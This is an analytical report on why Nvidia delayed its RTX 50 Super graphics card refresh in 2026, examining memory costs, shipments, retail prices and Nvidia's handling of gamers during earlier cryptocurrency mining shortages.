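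AI companies, unlike gamers, can use the hardware to earn money. Huang told investors in August that he had heard customers were recovering their investment in less than a year. He was promoting his own products, but an AI company that expected to recover its investment nearly that quickly could accept a 15% price increase much more easily than someone buying a card to play games.

### What a 24 GB RTX 5080 would cost

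The table shows what it would cost to replace the RTX 5080's eight 2 GB chips with 3 GB chips at two to three times the price, for three possible prices of a 2 GB chip.

| Price of a 2 GB chip | Eight 2 GB chips | Eight 3 GB chips | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | $160 to $240 | $80 to $160 |
| $20 | $160 | $320 to $480 | $160 to $320 |
| $30 | $240 | $480 to $720 | $240 to $480 |

The card would have 50% more memory, but the memory would cost 100% to 200% more. At $20 per chip, Nvidia would have to raise the $999 launch price to between $1,159 and $1,319 to recover the added cost. It would have to charge $1,384 to $1,769 to keep the 58.5% gross margin that S&P Global estimated for its gaming business. Card makers and shops would probably add their own markup too.

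The extra memory would mainly help with games that need more than 16 GB, and with AI models. At the higher end of the price range, the card would cost close to the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, though the 5090 has 32 GB and about twice as many cores.

Even if 3 GB chips cost no more per gigabyte than 2 GB chips, Nvidia would have to consider what else it could do with the extra 8 GB. The values per gigabyte above are a rough guide. They are based on the assumption that the RTX 5080's other parts cost $350, in which case the card also earns $41 per GB.

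| Other use for 8 GB of memory | How much more the 24 GB card would have to sell for |
|---|---|
| More ordinary RTX 5080s | $325 |
| Vera Rubin systems | $420 to $560 |
| RTX PRO 6000 cards | $650 |

The memory on two 24 GB cards would be enough for three ordinary ones, so a company short of memory could reasonably prefer to sell the three. Even without AI customers, Nvidia would therefore need to charge about $325 more for a 24 GB card. AI and professional customers raise the required price further.

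The amount of memory involved is small by the standards of the AI business. Nvidia would save 8 million GB for every million 24 GB cards it replaced with ordinary RTX 5080s. If memory makers could switch all of that capacity to AI, it would supply about 5,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, worth $560 million in revenue, or 0.5% of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter. Nvidia could have released the refresh without noticeably slowing its AI business, although it would have earned less from the memory.

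### Four explanations for the delay

Reports of the delay predated The Information's story. Shortly after CES in January 2026, Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 “SUPER” GPU Delay Linked To 3 Factors* relayed claims from industry sources that Nvidia had postponed the refresh indefinitely. They blamed the use of production lines for AI GPUs, the cost and supply of memory, and a lack of competition from AMD. One of the two outlets behind the article was Board Channels, the forum that later produced conflicting rumors about the 24 GB RTX 5080.

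These claims combine two problems, that Nvidia couldn't get memory and that memory cost too much. Separating them gives four possible explanations, each with different consequences.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Nvidia redirected memory to AI | New professional cards with plenty of GDDR7 appear while gaming cards wait, even if gamers would pay more |
| The refresh was too expensive to sell | Nvidia holds back the gaming cards that need the most extra memory, and releases them if memory becomes cheaper |
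| AMD posed no threat | Nvidia delays the refresh even when memory is cheap, and hurries if AMD prepares a strong rival |
| Nvidia had too few chips or engineers | Nvidia delays products that need new designs or more chips, and tries to earn more from each chip it has |

#### AMD

According to Mujtaba, AMD had delayed its next generation of cards until 2027, so Nvidia risked few sales by waiting. But he doubted that this was a reason why Nvidia waited. Nvidia's newest cards compete mainly with the Nvidia cards people already own, and gamers had been complaining that those had too little memory. The refresh would have addressed that complaint whatever AMD did.

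The timing also makes this explanation less likely. Nvidia had designed the refresh and, according to Mujtaba, shared specifications with its partners in the second half of 2025. AMD's 2025 cards were already on sale by then, so Nvidia knew how weak the competition was at the top of the market when it went ahead. News of AMD's delay might have changed Nvidia's plans, but the memory market was changing much faster. Weak competition probably made the delay easier but wasn't the reason for it.

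#### Chips and engineers

Nvidia had already designed the refresh it held back, so a shortage of engineers can't be the reason. Such a shortage could help explain a late RTX 60 series, which needs new chips, but no published account of the December decision mentions engineers.

Limited production at TSMC is more plausible. When a financial analyst asked Huang in August to rank the constraints on Nvidia's growth, he said "our entire supply chain is challenged" and did not single out memory. The industry sources also said AI GPUs were getting priority on production lines. Mujtaba connected this to Huang's announcement at CES that Rubin was in full production. But Kress said production shipments of Vera Rubin began only in August, so it is unclear how much manufacturing capacity Rubin needed in January.

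A GPU shortage would have given Nvidia a reason to release the refresh. The 24 GB RTX 5080 would have used the same GPU as the ordinary 5080, so selling it at a higher price would have let Nvidia earn more from each scarce chip. A memory shortage instead favors cards with less memory. Limited GPU production could therefore explain why Nvidia might make fewer RTX 50 cards in total, but it doesn't explain well why Nvidia would delay a refresh that mostly added memory.

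#### Expensive memory or a choice to favor AI

The remaining two explanations are hard to separate because AI demand is one of the main reasons memory is expensive. If Nvidia had to buy all its memory at the market price, that price would already reflect what AI customers were willing to pay. Nvidia could then abandon the refresh only because gamers wouldn't cover the cost, and the memory would go to AI without anyone at Nvidia choosing to send it there.

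Holding back gaming cards is a more deliberate choice if Nvidia already has the memory, or a contract to buy it below the market price. Nvidia could then sell a refresh of its gaming cards at a profit and still prefer to use the memory in another product. Its long-term contracts make this possible, but Nvidia hasn't published their prices, and it signed many of them after the decision.

The products Nvidia released in 2026 fit both explanations. Nvidia may have released the RTX PRO 5500 to favor professional customers, but those customers could also better afford expensive memory. The 12 GB laptop version of the RTX 5070 needed only four 3 GB chips, which kept the added cost down.

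In November 2025, Nvidia still thought it could keep its gross margin in the mid-70s percent, so the cost of memory alone is less likely to have persuaded managers to stop the refresh in December. They may have been more worried about getting enough memory, which fits their reported explanation that AI chips needed to come first. But gaming cards have lower margins than AI systems, so an increase in memory prices that Nvidia considered manageable for the whole company might still have made the refresh unattractive.

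If the reports about 3 GB chips are accurate, the 24 GB RTX 5080 had become so expensive to make by the summer that Nvidia would have had good reason to hold it back even if no AI customers had wanted the memory.

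## Prices, shipments and market share during the pause

Companies shipped about as many graphics cards during the pause as in the year before, but the cards cost much more. They shipped roughly 35.5 million desktop cards in the first nine months of 2026, 8% more than in the same months of 2025. At the end of November, the cheapest RTX 5080 in the US cost $1,799, 80% above its list price (Kampman, 2026, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*).

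### Desktop card shipments

The shipment figures are Jon Peddie Research's quarterly estimates for desktop PCs, excluding laptops. The table combines the firm's reports, such as *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025), with market shares from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026), KitGuru's *Jon Peddie Research report highlights sluggish Q1 for PC market* (2026) and Olšan's *Drahé paměti už dopadly na výrobce GPU*. Some shares are calculated from the others by subtraction, and the last column is the total multiplied by Nvidia's share.

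| Quarter | Cards shipped (million) | Nvidia | AMD | Intel | Nvidia cards (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9.2 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 8.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 10.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 11.0 |
| Q4 2025, revised | 11.9 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 10.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 10.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 11.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | 89% | 9% | 2% | 10.0 |

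A card can count as shipped long before anyone buys it. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) quotes the website 3D Center's warning that the figures track deliveries to the companies that build graphics cards, which may have been stockpiling before prices rose. Olšan points out that the totals also include cards people buy to run AI models, so fewer cards went to gamers than the table lists.

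Later revisions can change the estimates a lot. Jon Peddie Research first estimated that 11.5 million cards shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025 and that AMD's share was 5%. It later added 400,000 AMD cards, raising that share to 8%. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) compares AMD's latest share of 9% with the old 5% and concludes that AMD has clearly gained ground, but the gain is only about one point from the revised figure. AMD shipped about a million cards in each of the second and third quarters of 2026, and its share rose because Nvidia shipped fewer.

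*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives the increase over the year as both 28.3% and 8.3%. The first figure matches the totals, but it is a poor guide to the market because the RTX 50 series was only just arriving in early 2025 and was hard to find. Combined shipments for the second and third quarters were almost unchanged, at 23.6 million in 2025 and 23.7 million in 2026.

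Graphics board shipments usually fall in the second quarter, but in 2026 they rose to a four-year high. In *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026), Peddie suggested that people had rushed to buy before prices rose further. Shipments then fell by 9.9% in the third quarter, when they normally rise by 13.6%, according to Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026).

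In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026), Peddie listed several causes of the fall in shipments. Memory and other parts had become so expensive that many buyers would not pay the new prices, and others had already bought early. PC makers were keeping their stocks low, people were building fewer PCs themselves, and the supply of GPUs had tightened. He also noted that owners had no new products to give them a reason to replace their cards. The pause may therefore have reduced sales, but he did not estimate by how much.

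Even so, shipments in 2026 have been stronger than forecasters expected. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*, the forecast early in the year was that they would fall by nearly 10%. For that to happen, fourth-quarter shipments would have to drop to about 5 million, less than half the third-quarter figure.

### The reported production cuts

Nvidia shipped about 22.1 million desktop cards in the first half of 2026, up from 21.8 million in the previous six months. These figures do not fit reports from late 2025 that Nvidia might cut gaming GPU production by up to 40%. A 40% cut would have reduced shipments to about 13.1 million.

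Nvidia's total includes older models, so shipments of RTX 50 cards may have fallen by more than the total shows. But if RTX 50 shipments had been cut by 40%, older cards would have had to make up about 9 million of the 22.1 million total, and the RTX 3060 only returned in June. Nvidia could also have made fewer GPUs and shipped some from stock, though probably not for long.

Nvidia more plausibly saved memory by shifting production to cards that use less of it. One RTX 5090 has as much memory as four 8 GB RTX 5060s, so Nvidia could have shipped as many cards as before with much less GDDR7. The shipment totals don't list models separately, but Peddie reported a jump in sales of high-end cards in the second quarter, which suggests that any such shift came later.

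A smaller cut in GPU supplies could have contributed to the 11% fall in Nvidia's shipments in the third quarter, and a larger one may be under way. WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) reports a 20% to 30% cut from November 2026 to January 2027, just after prices had eased slightly. The only source is the Board Channels forum, and Nvidia has not confirmed the cut. If it applied worldwide and started from the third-quarter level, Nvidia's shipments would fall from 10.0 million to between 7 and 8 million a quarter.

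### What the cards cost

The table compares US prices for two of the most expensive RTX 50 cards and the cheapest one.

| Card | List price | Early 2025 | February 2026 | October or November 2026 | Latest price above list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $3,410 | About $3,500 | $6,500 | 225% |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,264 | About $1,400 | $1,799 | 80% |
| RTX 5050 | $249 | Not yet on sale | About $270 | $420 | 69% |

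The early 2025 prices, from TechPowerUp, are for two Asus cards. The RTX 5090 was a liquid-cooled luxury version that cost $3,099 at launch, so its price overstates what a basic model cost. The RTX 5080 was a basic model that Asus originally sold for $999.

The February prices for the top two cards are estimates, based on the November 2025 prices of $2,500 and $1,000 in Tom's Hardware's *$1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* (2026) plus the US increase of about 40% in TechRadar's *Absurd GPU pricing update* (2026). The RTX 5050 estimate is its list price plus the average international increase of 8.7%. The latest RTX 5090 price is from TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026), and the RTX 5050 price is from TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

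Graphics cards were expensive at launch, well before the memory shortage, but then became cheaper. By late 2025, US shops were selling most models from the RTX 5060 to the RTX 5080 at or below list price, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 Series GPU prices finally hit MSRP and below*. The RTX 5070, which has a list price of $549, cost $480 in November 2025 and $550 by February 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Price increases measured from November 2025 therefore start from an unusually low point.

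Some graphics card prices fell during the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), but in the summer prices began rising much faster than before. By the end of October, cards cost 35% more than three months earlier.

TechSpot records the lowest in-stock price for each model in each of ten countries. This excludes listings priced higher than anyone would pay, but only one shop may have a card at the lowest price, and the method doesn't show how many people bought one. Other methods give very different results. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) lists the cheapest RTX 5060 in the US at $339 in August. HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* gave $470 for the same card that month because it used the median listing price.

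### Memory, tariffs and scarcity

Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 GB or 16 GB of memory and the same GPU, so comparing the two versions gives an estimate of how much memory contributed to price increases. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average price of the 8 GB version rose by 11.0% and that of the 16 GB version by 21.5%, according to Windows Report's *RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti Prices Surge*. Applied to their list prices of $379 and $429, those percentages give increases of about $42 and $92. The extra 8 GB therefore accounts for about $50 of the 16 GB version's increase, or $6.30 per GB.

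The next table applies that figure to other cards. The actual increases are Windows Report's percentages multiplied by each card's list price, except for the RTX 5090, which uses $2,500.

| Card | Memory | Increase explained by memory | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $50 | $42 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $76 | $75 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $101 | $92 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $101 | $187 |
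| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $101 | $246 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $202 | $790 |

Memory could explain the whole price increase on the cheaper cards, but only about 40% of it on the RTX 5080 and a quarter on the RTX 5090. Even these estimates may be too high, since the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti may have become more expensive partly because it was hard to find. The prices of the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of AMD's RX 9060 XT rose by 12.5% and 14.5%, a much smaller difference than between the two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti. The comparison isn't exact, because AMD uses the older GDDR6 memory.

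By late 2026, memory costs explained even less of the price increase for the most expensive cards. The RTX 5080 cost about $800 more than a year earlier, or $50 for each gigabyte of its memory, while the RTX 5090 cost $4,000 more, or $125 per gigabyte. Both cards use GDDR7, and no plausible difference between their memory chips could account for that gap. Most of the RTX 5090's increase must come from scarcity and from buyers, including AI users, who were willing to pay far more than the list price.

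The effect of tariffs is harder to isolate, but they can't be the main cause of the increases up to February, because prices rose around the world. TechRadar reported that the RTX 5090's price rose by 40% in the US and by about 50% in India and Poland. A tariff already in force in November 2025 would have raised prices in both November and February without adding to the increase between them.

But some cards' prices did rise more than average in the US. The RTX 5080 rose by about 40% there and by 25% across the ten countries. In October, the cheapest RTX 5050 in the US went from $310 to $420 in a month, while the card's price rose only a little in most other countries. Memory costs can't explain a difference between countries. Tariffs might, but so might low stocks at American shops, and the price data don't separate the two.

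TechSpot's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market* attributed strong shipments in the second quarter of 2025 to panic buying before new tariffs. Those early purchases make shipments in the same quarter of 2026 look weaker by comparison.

### Who paid more

Up to February, prices rose by more than 20% for every RTX 50 card with at least 16 GB of memory, and by less than 14% for every card with less. In the autumn, budget cards had large price increases too. The cheapest RTX 5050 cost $289 in August and 45% more about two months later.

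Buyers who can't afford an RTX 5050 have few other new Nvidia cards to choose from, unlike those priced out of an RTX 5080, who can buy a cheaper model. The price of the revived RTX 3060 had also risen to nearly $500. In late November, TechSpot put the price of entry-level cards at $500 and advised readers not to buy a graphics card unless they had to.

People building a whole PC also had to pay more for main memory. Shipments of desktop processors fell by about a third in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while graphics card shipments rose. About nine graphics cards shipped for every ten desktop processors that quarter, up from about five a year earlier. Many people were probably putting new cards into old PCs, although stockpiling and AI use would also raise the ratio.

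Large PC makers could protect themselves by buying parts early. The research firm Gartner (2026) said that first-quarter growth in PC shipments was "artificially inflated" because manufacturers and sellers were stocking up before prices rose. Individual buyers could also buy early, but only if they had the money at the time.

Graphics card makers passed on at least some of their costs. In November, the Chinese company Colorful reportedly raised the price it charges distributors for an RTX 5080 by about $420 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*). This shows that shops were not responsible for the whole rise in retail prices, but not how much of the money went to Colorful, Nvidia or the memory makers.

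Card makers' combined revenue could have risen even though they sold fewer cards. Jon Peddie Research's *Global add-in board market 8.8 billion in Q3’25* (2025) valued the 12.0 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. Shipments were 6.6% lower a year later, so a rise of just over 7% in the average price would have kept revenue level. Higher revenue wouldn't necessarily have meant higher profits, because the card makers' costs had also risen.

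### How much gamers lost

The pause itself arguably did little harm. The missing product was a refresh that would mostly have added memory, and existing cards could still run new games. Shipments reached a four-year high in the second quarter, so most people who wanted a card and could afford one were probably able to get it. Given the price of 3 GB memory chips, the refresh would probably have been too expensive for most gamers anyway.

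Buyers who waited for the RTX 5080 Super have the strongest complaint. TweakTown's *It's official, high-end gamers* advised high-end buyers to hold out for that card while the RTX 5090 was approaching $3,000. Someone who passed up an RTX 5080 at $1,000 in November 2025 would have had to pay $800 more for the same card a year later. Nvidia had made these buyers no promise, but it also didn't tell them to stop waiting.

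A refresh can also push down the prices of older cards. In January 2024, Nvidia launched the RTX 4080 Super at $999, $200 less than the original RTX 4080. A similar discount seems unlikely in 2026, when even five-year-old cards were getting more expensive. The price increases therefore hurt gamers much more than the missing refresh did.

### Strong demand or rationed supply

Higher prices and steady revenue don't show whether Nvidia was rationing its gaming cards. For example, selling 10 million cards at $500 each brings in $5 billion, and so does selling 8 million at $625. Nvidia could describe the second result as strong demand because buyers accepted a 25% price increase, while gamers could call it rationing because there were 2 million fewer cards to buy.

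Changes in shipments help show, to some extent, whether supply or demand drove prices. In the third quarter of 2026, prices rose quickly while shipments fell, which suggests that cards had become scarcer or more expensive to make. If gamers had simply lost interest, shops would have had to lower their prices to sell their stock. In the second quarter, shipments rose even though high-end cards were becoming more expensive, which fits strong demand better.

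It is harder to tell scarcity from higher costs. Card makers willing to pay the new price would get all the GPUs they ordered if costs were the only problem, but not if Nvidia was rationing them. Nvidia's unfilled orders and its prices for GPUs and memory would settle the question, but it publishes neither.

The price of the RTX 5090 is a sign of rationing. By the earlier estimate, if Nvidia received the whole price increase, a card sold for about $3,300 would earn it as much per gigabyte of memory as the professional RTX PRO 6000. A card sold for $6,500 would earn more than twice as much. That would give Nvidia good reason to make more of them, yet TechSpot described reports that supply was severely constrained. Professional cards may also have become more expensive since 2025, or shops and card makers may be keeping most of the extra money. If neither is true, Nvidia must have been unable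 or unwilling to make more.

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware that could show how many RTX 50 series cards went to gamers. If shipments stayed high while the cards spread slowly among Steam users, many of them would probably be in warehouses or running AI models.

The survey's results change slowly, however, because it covers old PCs as well as new ones. If a fifth of players replaced their card each year and 80% of those players chose the RTX 50 series, the series would reach only 16% of all players after a year. Participation is voluntary, and the mix of countries can change from month to month, so a card can seem to gain or lose popularity even if nobody has replaced one. Valve also found in 2018 that it had been overcounting internet café customers. Several months of results are therefore a better guide than one, though even they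 can't show how many people wanted a new card but decided not to buy it.

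## How Nvidia treated gamers in earlier shortages

Nvidia publicly sided with gamers during two earlier shortages of graphics cards. In January 2018 it asked shops to put gamers ahead of cryptocurrency miners, and in 2021 it limited its gaming cards' mining performance. Gaming brought in about half of Nvidia's revenue during those shortages, compared with 7% in fiscal 2026.

### The mining boom of 2017 and 2018

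Miners wanted graphics cards because Ethereum, the network behind the currency ether, paid people to win a guessing race. A miner's computer combined a batch of recent transactions with a number and ran them through a hash function, a formula whose result can't be predicted without running it. If the result fell below a target, the miner earned some ether; otherwise, the computer tried another number. The guesses were independent, so a GPU could make many at once. Ethereum's formula also needed fast memory, which graphics cards have.

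A card's income depended on its share of all the guessing:

daily income = (card's guesses per second ÷ network's guesses per second) × ether paid out per day × price of ether

The price of ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), which settled its case against Nvidia. Mining ether became much more profitable, at least until enough new miners joined to shrink everyone's share.

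Graphics card prices had risen on the scale of 2026 before. The average price of a GTX 1060, a mid-range gaming card, rose 61%, from about $285 in June 2017 to $460 in January 2018, when the card was already a year and a half old, according to Game Informer (2018). Wccftech's *NVIDIA Asks Retailers To Stop Selling To Miners* (2018) reported that graphics cards were selling for two to three times their original list prices.

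In January 2018, Nvidia spokesman Boris Böhles told the German website ComputerBase that gamers came first for the company and that it was advising shops to favor them over miners, according to Vice. Nvidia also asked shops to limit orders to two cards per person, Wccftech reported, and sold cards on its own website.

Nvidia asked retailers to make sure gamers got graphics cards, but did not require it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Asks Retailers to Ensure Gamers Get Graphics Cards* (2018) noted that the request did nothing about prices, and PCGamesN dismissed it in an article titled *Nvidia's anti-miner retailer advice is just an empty gesture to PC gamers*. Shops had little reason to turn away miners who would pay more and buy in bulk, and a miner could get around a two-card limit by placing several orders. The request also came late, since Vice had reported the shortage the previous June.

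Nvidia had already launched processors made only for mining in 2017 and marketed them to large operations. The SEC found that Nvidia's senior managers had wanted to capture the miners' demand while protecting the supply of GPUs for gamers. They said this inside the company, so the January appeal was probably more than public relations. The mining products brought in $273 million in fiscal 2018 and $306 million in fiscal 2019, or about 5% of gaming revenue in each year, according to NVIDIA's *FY2019 10-K*.

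### Unsold cards after the crash

Demand from cryptocurrency miners collapsed in 2018. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q3 FY 2019 Results* reported that graphics card companies had bought too many GPUs to keep up with the boom and now had older cards they couldn't sell. In November, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $2.7 billion for the following quarter, compared with the $3.4 billion Wall Street had expected. Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips* reported that Nvidia also suspended production of some parts so that excess stock could sell.

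Jensen Huang called this a "crypto hangover" and said Nvidia had expected demand to recover sooner once card prices fell, according to Fortune (2018). "We thought we had done a better job managing the cryptocurrency dynamics," he said. Nvidia also blamed a weaker economy, particularly in China, and disappointing sales of some of its new high-end RTX cards.

Eight years before the pause, Nvidia took $185 million in charges over two quarters for parts and chips it no longer expected to use. Most of that, $128 million, was for "excess DRAM [memory] and other components". Gaming revenue still rose 13% over the fiscal year because the first half had been strong.

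### The settlement over mining revenue

The SEC (2022) announced that Nvidia had agreed on 6 May 2022 to pay $5.5 million to settle charges that it had not properly told investors how much its gaming business depended on cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The case covered the quarters that ended in July and October 2017, when gaming revenue rose by 52% and 25% from a year earlier. Sales staff, especially in China, had told Nvidia that miners were buying many of the gaming cards. The company couldn't track individual buyers, but its employees also estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. Nvidia did not mention mining's role in its quarterly reports.

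Nvidia's quarterly reports did mention mining when discussing sales of its special mining chips, under another heading. The SEC found that this made the omission worse, because it gave investors the impression that mining had little effect on gaming. Nvidia's annual report of February 2018 named mining as a significant factor in its gaming growth. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results* lists mining last among five reasons for that quarter's strong gaming sales.

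The order does not specify how much of the gaming revenue came from miners. It also doesn't establish that Nvidia intended to deceive anyone, because negligence is enough for the violations it describes. Investors who sued Nvidia went further, alleging that mining had been "rocket fuel" for the gaming business, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024).

When Nvidia told shops that gamers came first, it therefore had information that miners were raising its gaming sales but had not yet said so in its quarterly reports. The case also shows a weakness in Nvidia's old gaming figures, which counted products designed for gamers no matter who bought them. If Nvidia still published a gaming figure in 2026, it would include cards that people bought to run AI models.

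### The pandemic shortage

The next shortage began in 2020, when people stuck at home bought more gaming hardware, companies bought more workstations and data center equipment, and chip factories around the world could not keep up. The price of ether was also rising again, which brought back the miners.

Nvidia had been ordering parts about six months ahead. It began placing orders it could not cancel at least twelve months ahead, and sometimes paid premiums or deposits to secure supplies, according to NVIDIA's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* put the company's purchase and supply obligations at $9.0 billion in January 2022, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

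Nvidia's data center business was already large by then, but gaming does not seem to have suffered for it. In fiscal 2022, gaming revenue grew by 61% and data center revenue by 58%. Making more data center GPUs also did not directly reduce the supply of gaming GPUs, because Samsung made the RTX 30 gaming GPUs while TSMC made the main data center GPU of the same generation.

### The mining limiter

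In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, the same card that returned to shops in 2026, would mine ether at about half its normal speed. The card's driver, the software that lets the PC control it, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm but did not affect games. That spring, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, while cards it had already sold kept their full mining speed. By January 2022, nearly all the RTX 30 desktop cards it shipped had the limiter.

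A mining limiter can help gamers by lowering the price miners will pay for a card. If a card earned a miner $6 a day and the miner wanted the money back within 250 days, the miner would pay up to $1,500 and outbid a gamer willing to pay $900. At half speed, the card would earn $3 a day and be worth only $750 to the miner, so the gamer would get it. At 70% speed, it would be worth $1,050, and the miner would again outbid the gamer.

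Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the mining limiter but quickly withdrew it, and a program called NBMiner later brought mining back to 70% of full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time.

In 2022 the mining company NiceHash defeated the limiter completely on most cards. In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware tested NiceHash's software on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's speed rose from 77 million guesses a second to between 108 and 110 million. The newest version of the limiter, on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, lasted a little longer before NiceHash restored 90% of those cards' mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

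By the time the limiter was defeated, it made little difference. Card prices were already dropping, and some models sold at or below list price. An RTX 3080 Ti earning $3.50 a day would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum was about to abandon mining, which it did in September 2022.

It's hard to say how many cards the limiter saved for gamers. It probably deterred some miners early on, when it still halved their income, but prices fell because mining demand weakened. Nvidia had warned investors that it could not predict whether the limiter and its mining chips would work, and it had little idea how many of its customers were miners.

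### Why Nvidia preferred gamers

Miners' demand for graphics cards could disappear suddenly if the price of ether fell, or if a better specialized chip or a change in Ethereum's rules made the cards useless for mining. TechPowerUp pointed out in 2018 that gamers who switched from PCs to consoles would be hard to win back.

Selling cards to miners could also reduce Nvidia's later sales to gamers. A mining card with display sockets works as a gaming card, so a miner who quits can sell it to a gamer who might otherwise have bought a new one. In 2022, Nvidia listed such resales among its risks, warning that used cards could lower retail prices and reduce demand for new ones.

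### Was the limiter a way to charge miners more?

On the day it announced the limiter, Nvidia also announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a new line of cards for mining only. The limiter may therefore have been a way to charge miners more. A company can earn more by charging its richer customers a higher price, but only if they can't buy the cheaper product instead. In 2017, miners could buy gaming cards instead of Nvidia's mining chips. The limiter made that option less attractive.

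The CMP cards also had no display sockets, so miners could not easily resell them to gamers. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* said the company left out the sockets to improve airflow. It also said the cards did not reduce the supply for gamers because they did not meet the specifications for GeForce GPUs. That is plausible for the GPUs themselves, since chipmakers often find other uses for imperfect chips. But mining cards also need memory and circuit boards, and many parts were scarce in 2021.

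If Nvidia planned to charge miners more, the sales figures suggest the plan wasn't very successful. CMP revenue was $550 million in fiscal 2022, equal to 4.4% of gaming revenue. That was a slightly smaller proportion than in fiscal 2018, when there was no limiter. About $421 million of the CMP revenue came in the first half of fiscal 2022, and only $24 million in the last quarter. Most miners who still wanted Nvidia hardware probably kept buying gaming cards.

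In 2017, Nvidia's managers had wanted both to sell to miners and to protect gamers, and the 2021 measures fit both aims. The limiter also probably cost Nvidia very little, so it is weak evidence of loyalty to gamers. Gaming cards were selling out anyway, so a card that a miner didn't buy could go to a gamer, and shops and resellers kept much of the extra money that buyers paid.

Helping gamers would probably cost Nvidia more in 2026 than during the mining booms, because it could earn more by using the same memory in professional cards. Nvidia's treatment of gamers during those booms therefore doesn't show whether it would give up that kind of profit for them.

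### What is different in 2026

| | 2017 to 2018 | 2020 to 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming's share of revenue | 57% (fiscal 2018), 53% (fiscal 2019) | 47% (fiscal 2021), 46% (fiscal 2022) | 7% (fiscal 2026) |
| Main rivals to gamers | Miners | Miners | AI companies |
| What was scarce | Gaming cards | Many kinds of chips and parts | Memory |
| Nvidia's main response for gamers | Appeal to shops, mining chips | Limiter, mining chips | Older cards, 12 GB laptop GPU |

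During the mining booms, Nvidia could favor gamers, then its core business, over cryptocurrency miners it barely knew. Gamers now compete for supply with Nvidia's most important buyers, the AI data center customers who bring in more than 90% of its revenue. Favoring gamers today would put a small part of the business ahead of those customers.

A limiter wouldn't solve the problem either. The earlier limiter made finished cards less useful to the buyers it targeted, but AI data centers mostly take up memory production capacity before gaming cards are made, and no driver can prevent that. Nvidia could try to slow down AI software on GeForce cards to discourage people from buying them for AI, but this could also affect its own DLSS, which uses a neural network, and the many owners who use their cards for both games and AI.

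Used hardware is also less of a threat. A gamer can't plug a GPU from a Vera Rubin rack into a PC, so AI companies that replace their equipment won't flood the market with cheap gaming cards. Professional cards are an exception, but Nvidia probably sells far fewer of those.

Nvidia also plans much further ahead now. In fiscal 2019 its customers mostly used ordinary purchase orders, and Nvidia said only a small part of its backlog was non-cancelable. In 2026 it has multi-year memory contracts, and customers such as Amazon have plans that run into 2028. Its supply obligations were about 1.2 times quarterly revenue in January 2022, while its supply commitments were 3.4 times quarterly revenue in October 2026.

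Long contracts make AI demand look steadier than mining demand, but they don't guarantee that it will stay steady. Nvidia's supply contracts oblige it to buy memory even if AI companies no longer want the finished systems. It also made large commitments before the 2022 downturn, and NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess" that year. A similar swing in AI would cost Nvidia far more, though it could make memory for gaming cards cheap again.

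### Three shortages at one company

Gaming's share of revenue, the buyers competing with gamers, and the component in short supply all changed between the mining booms and 2026, so it's impossible to tell from the comparison which change mattered most. Even if gaming still brought in half its revenue, Nvidia might have delayed the refresh, because favoring gamers would not have increased the supply of memory. But it would have had a much stronger reason to reserve some of the memory it could get for gaming cards.

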